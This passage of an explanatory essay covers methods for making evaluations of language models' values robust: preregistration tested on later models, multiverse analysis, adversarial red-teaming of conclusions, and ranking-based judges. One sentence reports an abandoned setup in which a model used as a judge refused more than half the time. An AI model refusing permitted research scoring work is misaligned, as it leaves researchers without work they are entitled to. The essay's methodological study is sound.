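Two of the four hacks failed, so the mitigation rate for this configuration is 50%. Over all configurations, the rate is 73.9% in the review task (17 of 23 hacks, 95% confidence interval 53.5% to 87.5%) and 72.7% in the diet task (32 of 44 hacks, 95% confidence interval 58.2% to 83.7%).

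Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol, with one exception. They registered it on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had hacked the model before it, GPT 5.4, and six of them failed on Grok. GPT 5.4 was not on the registered list of pilot models because it had just been released. Including it did not make the result look stronger. If GPT 5.3 Chat had been the earlier model instead, all five configurations that hacked it would have failed on Grok.

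A researcher could try to game the test by registering the configuration most likely to carry over to a new model. Thomas and colleagues simulated this by choosing either the most extreme configuration on the latest model or the one that had hacked the most models so far, and at least 60% of the hacks still failed. When they considered one company's models at a time, at least half failed, though some of those groups were very small. The median wait was about ten days for a researcher who registered on a random date.

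Using a newer model alone would have given less protection. Four of the six models released after the registration could be hacked by at least one of the 11 configurations, so a researcher free to search the configurations would often have found one that worked. A researcher could also cheat by privately registering many configurations and revealing only the one that worked. Registries make this harder by blocking near-duplicate plans or publishing every plan after a delay.

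### How much of the protection is real?

The 72.7% in the diet result is weaker evidence than it looks. A model choosing at random on each of 100 pairs would reach the 53% threshold about 31% of the time. Only 24% of the valid combinations of model and configuration reached it, and just two of the 44 hacks reached 59%, the level that Thomas and colleagues give for statistical significance. Most of these hacks could therefore be noise. By chance alone, about 69% of them would have failed on the next model, which is close to what happened. The protocol worked, but testing the same model on new diaries would probably have worked about as well.

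The review task is a better test because a model that labels 13% of human reviews as AI-written has a real fault. On this task, about 12% of all valid combinations crossed the 3% threshold, while 26% of configurations that had just hacked one model also hacked the next. Hacks usually failed on the next model, but they were about twice as likely to work as an average configuration, so successive models seem to share some errors.

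The diet task offers weak evidence of the same thing. In one configuration, the model first saw a few labelled examples, and its hacks carried over in five of eight cases. This configuration stood out among the 11 only once the results were known, so the pattern might be chance, but labelled examples could easily push several models in the same direction.

Thomas and colleagues checked whether the safeguard also suppressed true findings. They resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs, then compared how often the next model confirmed an effect with how often the same model confirmed it on another resample. The rates were similar, with overlapping confidence intervals at every effect size. This is reassuring for calories, which different models can estimate from the same list of foods. It is less reassuring for values, because there is no comparable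 reason to expect a new model's values to match the old one's.

### From labelled texts to a model's values

When a hack failed in these experiments, Thomas and colleagues knew that the original result had been false. People who evaluate models' values have no known answer to check their results against. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model leans towards Türkiye, registers the test, and then sees the next model lean towards Germany. The first result may have come from her choice of format, or the first model may really have leaned towards Türkiye and its successor was trained differently.

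For the same reason, the protocol cannot settle a claim about a named model that has already been released. If GPT-4o's successor treated every nationality equally, that would neither confirm nor refute the exchange rates that Mazeika and colleagues reported for GPT-4o. Even models from one company can differ, as they did on Anthropic's questions about welfare trade-offs.

Agreement between models can also mislead. The bare question shifted all five of Trhlik and colleagues' models towards the Global North. An evaluator who registered that question could have confirmed a northern lean in one new model after another without learning that her format partly caused it. Khan and colleagues also cite research in which GPT models consistently favoured self-expression, a group of values that includes tolerance and personal freedom. If the next GPT model gave the same result, she still wouldn't know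 whether the models shared a value or reacted to the questionnaire in the same way.

One reply is to use the protocol only for general claims, such as "new models from the leading companies answer survey questions more like Germans than like Turks". The next model is then a fair test case, but a single model is weak evidence. If half of all new models fitted the claim, the first would fit it 50% of the time, while five independent models would all fit it only about 3% of the time. Models trained on similar text are not fully independent, so even five is a modest sample. Collecting that many need not take long, though. Thomas and colleagues tested six new models released within two months.

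The protocol can also support a claim about one model if the evaluator registers before that model's release. Her result then describes the model in a configuration she couldn't have chosen by looking at its answers. A company that plans to adopt the next version of a chatbot could use the protocol this way.

For a model already in use, a third party could hold back some of the questions. Thibault, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) propose a similar arrangement for data archives in *Reducing bias in secondary data analysis*. The organisation that holds the data releases part of it, perhaps the data from 1,000 of 10,000 participants. Researchers use that part to write an analysis script and get the rest only after registering the script. In the paper's survey of 103 researchers who had applied to use one such archive, 26% said the rule would make them less willing to use its data and 45% disagreed.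 Only 9% of those invited completed the survey.

An evaluator of values could develop her test on 40 questions, register it and let a third party run it on another 140 that she hasn't seen. This would stop her from choosing questions by their answers, as long as she couldn't guess the hidden ones from published surveys, but she could still choose a format by its results. If one format raised the model's score by 0.15 on her 40 questions, it would probably raise the score on the hidden questions too. To prevent this, the third party would also have to hold back formats, or at least wordings.

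### A sample preregistration

Data Colada, a blog by the designers of the registration website AsPredicted, advises researchers to specify their main analyses exactly and to keep the document short. The sample below is for the company that wants one chatbot for customers in Germany and Türkiye. The company has already chosen the model, so the evaluator can't wait for the next one.

| Item | Commitment |
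|---|---|
| Claim | The model's default answers to survey questions in English are closer to German averages than to Turkish ones, however the options are presented. The claim does not cover free text, advice to customers or other languages. |
| Questions | All 180 four-point questions that Khan and colleagues selected from GlobalOpinionQA. |
| Formats | Two option orders, two reply types (number or full text) and three wordings, for 12 configurations. Another team writes two of the wordings and releases them only after registration. |
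| Model | The exact version that the company will use, with no assigned persona. The script stops if the provider returns another version. |
| Sampling | 20 answers per question in each configuration, at a temperature of 1 and each in a new conversation, for 43,200 answers. |
| Scoring | The German lean, defined below, for each configuration and for the average of all 12. |
| Exclusions | The script repeats an unreadable reply once, then drops it. Refusals count as missing and appear in the report. A question drops out of every configuration if more than half of its replies are missing in any one of them. |
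| Checks | Before calculating any score, the evaluator reads 200 replies drawn at random. She applies each correction to the whole data set. |
| Earlier tests | Every prompt and model that the evaluator tried before registering, with the results. |
| Result that supports the claim | The average lean is above zero and above the lean of random answers, with 95% confidence intervals that exclude no difference in both comparisons. At least 10 of the 12 configurations lean German. |
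| Result that counts against the claim | The average lean is zero or below, or at least three configurations fail to lean German. |
| Any other result | Inconclusive. |

The score compares the model's distance from the two countries on each question:

German lean = (1/n) × Σ (|m − t| − |m − g|)

Here m is the model's average answer on a scale from 0 to 1, t and g are the Turkish and German averages, and n is the number of questions. A positive score means the model is closer to Germany. If the model averaged 0.60 on the importance of religion, its lean on that question would be |0.60 − 0.83| − |0.60 − 0.42| = 0.05.

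A program that picked options at random would average 0.50 on the same question and get a German lean of 0.25. It would look more German than the model only because the German average is near the middle of the scale. The comparison with random answers guards against this. The evaluator computes the confidence intervals by resampling questions, since thousands of repeated answers to the same 180 questions don't make the questions more varied.

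*Improving statistical reporting in psychology* notes that a registered claim provides a stronger test when it is more specific and easier to prove wrong. The row for results that count against the claim contributes most to this. If nine configurations favoured Germany and three favoured Turkey, the evaluator would have to report that the claim had failed, even if the average favoured Germany. Without that row, she could call the three exceptions minor.

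The evaluator should also register what happens if she departs from the plan. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) had a strict rule that any recorded deviation would make every claim "descriptive only". Its fourth study did deviate, so the paper applied the rule and gave no verdict. A milder rule would downgrade only the claims that the deviation could affect, but the evaluator would need to say in advance who decides which claims those are.

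## Reporting many test designs and inviting attempts to overturn the result

An evaluator who preregisters one configuration can't pick it for its result, but she learns nothing about the configurations she left out. Multiverse analysis means running all reasonable configurations of a study and reporting the whole spread of results. It has four steps:

1. List every choice that could reasonably have gone another way, such as the order of the options, with the defensible alternatives for each.
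2. Run every combination, or a random sample if there are too many.
3. Plot the results from lowest to highest, with marks under each one showing which options produced it. Statisticians call this plot a specification curve.
4. Change one choice at a time while holding the others fixed, and count how often the conclusion changes.

Sampling is often the only practical way to do the second step. A test with 576 configurations, 180 questions and 20 answers per question would require about 2.1 million answers. Testing a random 60 of those configurations would require 216,000, and the share of them that supports a claim would usually be within 12 percentage points of the share among all 576.

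### Twelve configurations, eight in agreement

Suppose the evaluator runs the 12 configurations from the sample preregistration to find out whether a model is closer to Germany or to Türkiye. The figures below are invented. A positive number means the model is closer to Germany.

| Option order | Reply type | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending | Number | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
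| Ascending | Full text | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Descending | Number | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Descending | Full text | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

Eight of the 12 results favour Germany. On a specification curve, the six results with options in ascending order would all rank above the six with options in descending order. Reversing the order changes the verdict in four of the six pairs that differ only in order. Changing the reply type changes it in two of six pairs, and changing the wording changes it in one of four sets of three.

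She can conclude that the average lean across these configurations is slightly German, at 0.02, and that its direction depends mostly on the option order. But she can't infer a 67% chance that the model is closer to Germany, because she chose the configurations herself rather than drawing them at random from all possible tests. Treating the results as 12 independent coin tosses would also be wrong, because results that share an option order tend to move together and so carry less information. Even if they were independent, eight or more heads would come up 19% of the time, so the result would be weak evidence of a German lean.

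The sample preregistration claimed a German lean "however the options are presented", and under its rules four failures count against that claim. The evaluator might reply that only the ascending order matters, because interviewers read out the options on religion in that order. That argument is reasonable but much less convincing if she thought of it after seeing which order favoured Germany.

### Three thousand versions of one study

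The best example here of the method used at scale comes from software engineering. In *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, Cassee and Feldt (2025) reanalysed a study that Cassee had co-written. The original study used data from 685 projects to examine how code reviews change after a project adopts continuous integration, software that automatically tests each change to the code. Its conclusion was that a year after adoption, programmers discussed the code less but made as many changes to it.

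Cassee and Feldt identified nine choices in the analysis and ran 3,072 combinations of them. Only six combinations, or 0.2%, reproduced all the original findings. About a third failed to confirm at least one finding, and another third contradicted at least one. In the rest, the software could not fit at least one of the four statistical models.

The 0.2% understates how well the original study held up, because a full match required the results for all four hypotheses to match the original in both direction and significance. The two findings about discussion each held up in about 20% of the combinations. All six full matches used 45-day periods, although the original study used 30-day periods. The rerun therefore seems not to have reproduced the published findings even with the published settings, so some of the disagreement may come from the rebuilt analysis rather than the nine choices.

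The breakdown by choice is more useful than the total. Changing only the length of the time periods altered the overall outcome in 86.3% of comparisons, while changing how the software rounded numbers altered it in 2%. An evaluator of models' values could break down her own results in the same way to find which parts of her test need better justification. The 0.2% figure is not evidence of how often tests of values would hold up.

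### Who decides what is reasonable?

Someone still has to choose the configurations, and that choice can determine the result. Suppose a model leans towards Germany in all 12 sound configurations. A critic then adds 24 more with a confusing prompt that makes the direction of the lean random. On average, 24 of the 36 will now favour Germany, the same two-thirds as in the fragile example above. A defender can pad the list too. Running each configuration at ten temperatures that barely affect the answers would turn 8 of 12 into 80 of 120, which looks far more solid but adds almost no information.

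Plotting the results separately for each choice would expose both tricks, since all the disagreement would appear under the confusing prompt and the temperature would make no difference. But a reader who saw only the share would be misled. Del Giudice and Gangestad, whose warning Balaji and colleagues take up, argued that most multiverse analyses do not justify the alternatives they include, and that the analysis can then become a "black hole".

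Cassee and Feldt suggest grading the reason for each choice. The weakest grade is no reason, as when a researcher accepts a program's default without noticing. Convention ranks next, followed by a general rule of thumb, evidence from the data, and finally a theory of what causes the effect, which is the strongest. An evaluator who uses a temperature of zero because earlier papers did is following convention. If her claim is about a company's chatbot, she would have a better reason for using the temperature at which the company will run it.

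ForkSCOPE, which Balaji and colleagues presented in September 2026, builds the list from decisions that analysts actually made. Language models extract each decision from the code of many finished analyses and group the alternatives into "forks", the points where analyses diverged. The researchers applied it to 223 analyses of the red-card question, 204 by AI agents and 19 by human teams, and found 317 forks, of which only 17 were both common and seriously contested. Of the most common forks, 60% had no equivalent in a list that other researchers had drawn up for the same agents' work.

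The write-ups alone would not have revealed all of these choices. The agents' reports mentioned about 64% of the decisions in their code, and the human teams' reports about 53%. ForkSCOPE also makes it harder to choose options to get a desired result. Its display shows which forks contribute most to differences in the outcome but hides the direction in which each option moves it, so a user has to choose between options on their merits.

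ForkSCOPE's list of forks is less arbitrary than one person's, but it varies between runs. Repeated runs on identical input gave between roughly 281 and 317 forks, although all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached reappeared in a second full run. Charting the 223 analyses a single time cost $804 in model calls. All 223 used the same data set, and the researchers have not yet studied how people use the tool. People still have to decide which options are acceptable. ForkSCOPE also can't find a choice that nobody made. If every published test of values had forced the model to choose, for example, ForkSCOPE would never list a neutral option.

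A full spread of results is only useful if readers take it in. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 people who had some statistical training. Participants gave estimates on questions such as whether having children affects how often people have affairs, saw results they believed an AI agent had produced, and then estimated again. For one question they saw a single result, always the highest or lowest of nine, and for another they saw either three results or all nine.

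When people saw several results, they relied less on the extreme ones. The weight they gave to extremes fell by 0.28 on a scale where 0 means ignoring a displayed result and 1 means adopting it. They also spent over two minutes longer on the task and found it harder. Showing nine results instead of three seemed to help slightly more, but the estimate was too uncertain to rely on.

This comparison favours the fuller display because the single result was always an extreme one, and a typical result would have left participants with less to correct. Still, only six of the 48 participants named a specific alternative model or variable when asked what they would try next. Readers of a single result mostly don't imagine the others, so the evaluator has to show them. Even then, one participant who saw several analyses picked the one closest to their existing beliefs. Human experts designed all nine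 analyses and the agent only carried them out, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would choose sensible alternatives themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that multiverses built by AI could help researchers p-hack by giving them more outcomes to choose from.

### Asking an opponent to reverse the conclusion

A multiverse analysis covers only the alternatives its author lists. Khan and colleagues therefore also recommend red-teaming, in which someone attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Here, an opponent tries to reverse a conclusion by making small changes to the test that the evaluator would have to accept as reasonable. Khan and colleagues set out no procedure, but their test of GPT-4o is an example of a successful attack, since adding a neutral option removed the ranking of nationalities.

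Red-teaming mainly protects against confirmation bias. The evaluator who expected Turkish values corrected 20 faults among the results she disliked and left 20 uncorrected among the results she liked. An opponent with the opposite motive would have looked for faults in the results she liked first.

Someone trying to overturn a result can cherry-pick too. If a conclusion holds in 90% of reasonable configurations, a critic who tries 20 of them at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one reversal, and publishing only that one would make a robust result look refuted. The two sides should agree beforehand which changes are allowed, how many attempts the critic gets, and whether an effect must change direction to count as a reversal or only shrink. The critic should then publish every attempt.

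Failed attempts to overturn a result are also informative. If at least 14% of all configurations reversed the conclusion, 20 randomly chosen configurations would all fail to reverse it less than 5% of the time. The evidence would be stronger if a skilled opponent who wanted to overturn the conclusion tried the configurations most likely to reverse it and failed.

Critics of the GPT-4o finding have published two main changes to the test. One adds a neutral option. The other states what happens to both groups, which shrank the exchange rates but kept the order of the groups. Citing only the neutral option would make the finding look weaker than the two results together do. A log of other changes, including any that made no difference, would better show how fragile the finding is.

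Balaji and colleagues built an AI auditor into ForkSCOPE. It tries to refute each reported finding and treats the finding as refuted unless the evidence supports it. Each check must also show the worst cases it found, so that nobody can substitute a more flattering sample. This is much cheaper than hiring a critic, but the auditor may miss the same errors as the rest of the system, which runs on the same family of models.

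Researchers who disagree can also design a test together, which psychologists call adversarial collaboration. The two teams that studied GPT-4o could agree to ask about unequal numbers of lives with a neutral answer available, write down their predictions, and have a third party run the test. Since both had agreed to the design, neither could then reject it because of the result. They might still disagree about what "no preference" means. And if both assumed that such questions measure values, the test would not check that assumption.

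### Remedies within the test

An evaluator can also improve the test itself. The available remedies correct different errors, so one can't stand in for another.

| Remedy | What it mainly guards against | Cost or side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Multiverse analysis | Narrow evaluation, and cherry-picking among the listed configurations | Each added choice multiplies the number of queries |
| Red-teaming | Confirmation bias in checking results | A skilled opponent's time, and a risk of selective attacks |
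| Adversarial collaboration | Confirmation bias in design and interpretation | Slow negotiation |
| Neutral options | Narrow evaluation that relies on forced choices | Stock replies, and fewer answers that distinguish between options |
| Several metrics | Narrow evaluation that relies on one score | Few or no extra queries, but more results to choose from |
| Dozens of samples per question | Sampling noise | Queries rise in proportion |
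| Held-out questions | Cherry-picking of questions | Someone else must keep the questions secret |
| Ranking instead of rating | Unstable scores from a judge | Extra model calls, and usually no neutral answer |

Neutral options are easy to add, but Mahajan and colleagues' study of moral dilemmas showed that they don't always make results more consistent. Running the test with and without them and reporting both results is safer. Extra metrics need hardly any new data, but Libovický used two measures and got opposite results on whether sampling made a model more American. If an evaluator adds metrics without naming the main one in advance, she only has more results to choose from.

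The number of samples an evaluator needs per question depends on her claim. If answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, ten samples per question leave a typical error of 0.32 on a single question but only 0.03 on the average of 144 questions. She therefore needs dozens or hundreds of samples per question for a claim about one question or about the shape of a distribution, and far fewer for a claim about an average over many questions.

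Held-out questions are a weak test of a claim if they closely resemble the original ones. Zhou and Ackerman's rankings predicted held-out choices well, but not the quality of the models' writing. Khan and colleagues found that one or two cultural dimensions grouped countries little better than chance. An evaluator who wants to make a claim about a whole culture should therefore hold out whole topics, rather than random questions from topics she has already tested.

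The evidence for ranking comes from *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026), which had language models judge how strongly texts support or oppose a given value. When rating, a judge scored each text from −10 to 10. When ranking, it put a few texts in order, and the researchers used a statistical method called the Plackett–Luce model to find the scores that best explained many such orderings. Under this method, a text with an underlying score 1 higher than another's should rank above it 73% of the time. The researchers used 10,000 texts for each of Schwartz's values.

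| Measure | Rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance between models' scores for a text | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Average gap between the highest and lowest score | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| How often models disagreed on whether a text supports or opposes the value | 48% | 29% |
| Average change in score after rewording the prompt | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on support or opposition | 82.5% | 86.8% |
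| Agreement with human labels on which of two texts is stronger | 77.4% | 84.2% |

Some of the fall in variance could be an effect of the scale. If the ranking method places more texts near the middle, the variance falls even when the models agree no better. That effect can't explain why agreement with human labels rose by four to seven percentage points. This gain is moderate, though, and models still disagreed about the direction of 29% of the texts.

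Kim and colleagues tested models as judges of texts, so their results apply to scoring free-text answers and not directly to a model's own survey answers. Their system scores a new answer by ranking it against five reference texts three times, whereas a rating would need only one call. Ranking can also conflict with another remedy, because a judge that has to put two texts in order can't call them equal. An evaluator who had a model rank nationalities to get steadier scores would reintroduce the forced choice.

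### A human-rights test with checks built in

*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these remedies at a total cost of about $1,000. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 144 scenarios in which a government limits one of 24 rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, then translated them into seven more languages with Google Translate. They measured how far eleven models endorsed each action, from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse), using both numerical answers and free-text answers that GPT-4.1 scored.

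In free text, every model was more willing to limit economic, social and cultural rights, such as education, than civil and political ones, such as a fair trial. When the researchers ran a test on each of the 11 models, they required a p-value below 0.0045 (0.05 divided by 11). This Bonferroni correction cuts the chance of at least one false positive in 11 independent tests from 43% to about 5%, but it also makes real differences easier to miss. The gap between the two kinds of rights met this threshold, with p-values below 0.001.

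Samway and colleagues also wrote scenarios for 14 matching articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. Average endorsement of the paired articles correlated at 0.66, so the results do not depend entirely on one charter. But the Convention mostly covers civil and political rights, so it is a poor check on the gap between those rights and economic rights.

The two answer formats sometimes gave clearly different results. Four people rated 20 of the scenarios, and none of the 11 models differed significantly from them when answering with a number, while nine did in free text. These counts make the difference between formats look larger than it is. Ignoring direction, the average gap between models and people was 0.22 points with numbers and 0.44 in free text, and three models had a larger gap with numbers. After finding this disagreement, the researchers based their main results on free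 text because it is closer to real use. That is sensible, but a multiverse analysis would include the gap between kinds of rights in both formats.

Samway and colleagues' check of their automated judge, GPT-4.1, was more reassuring. Two people scored 100 free-text answers. One gave exactly the same score as GPT-4.1 on 80% of them and the other on 62%, while the two people agreed with each other on only 56%. The paper also discloses, as papers rarely do, an earlier setup that was abandoned, in which Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge and refused more than half the time.

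The weakest check is the one on the translations. Models endorsed limits on rights more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English. To verify the translations, the researchers translated them back into English and measured how similar they were to the originals. In one published scenario, a hurricane leaves much of a country without power, meaning electricity, but the Chinese version uses *quánlì*, which means political power. That word translates back into English as "power", so the check would miss the mistake. One wrong word may matter little, but similar errors could explain part of the difference between languages, and a Chinese speaker who read the scenarios would have noticed them.
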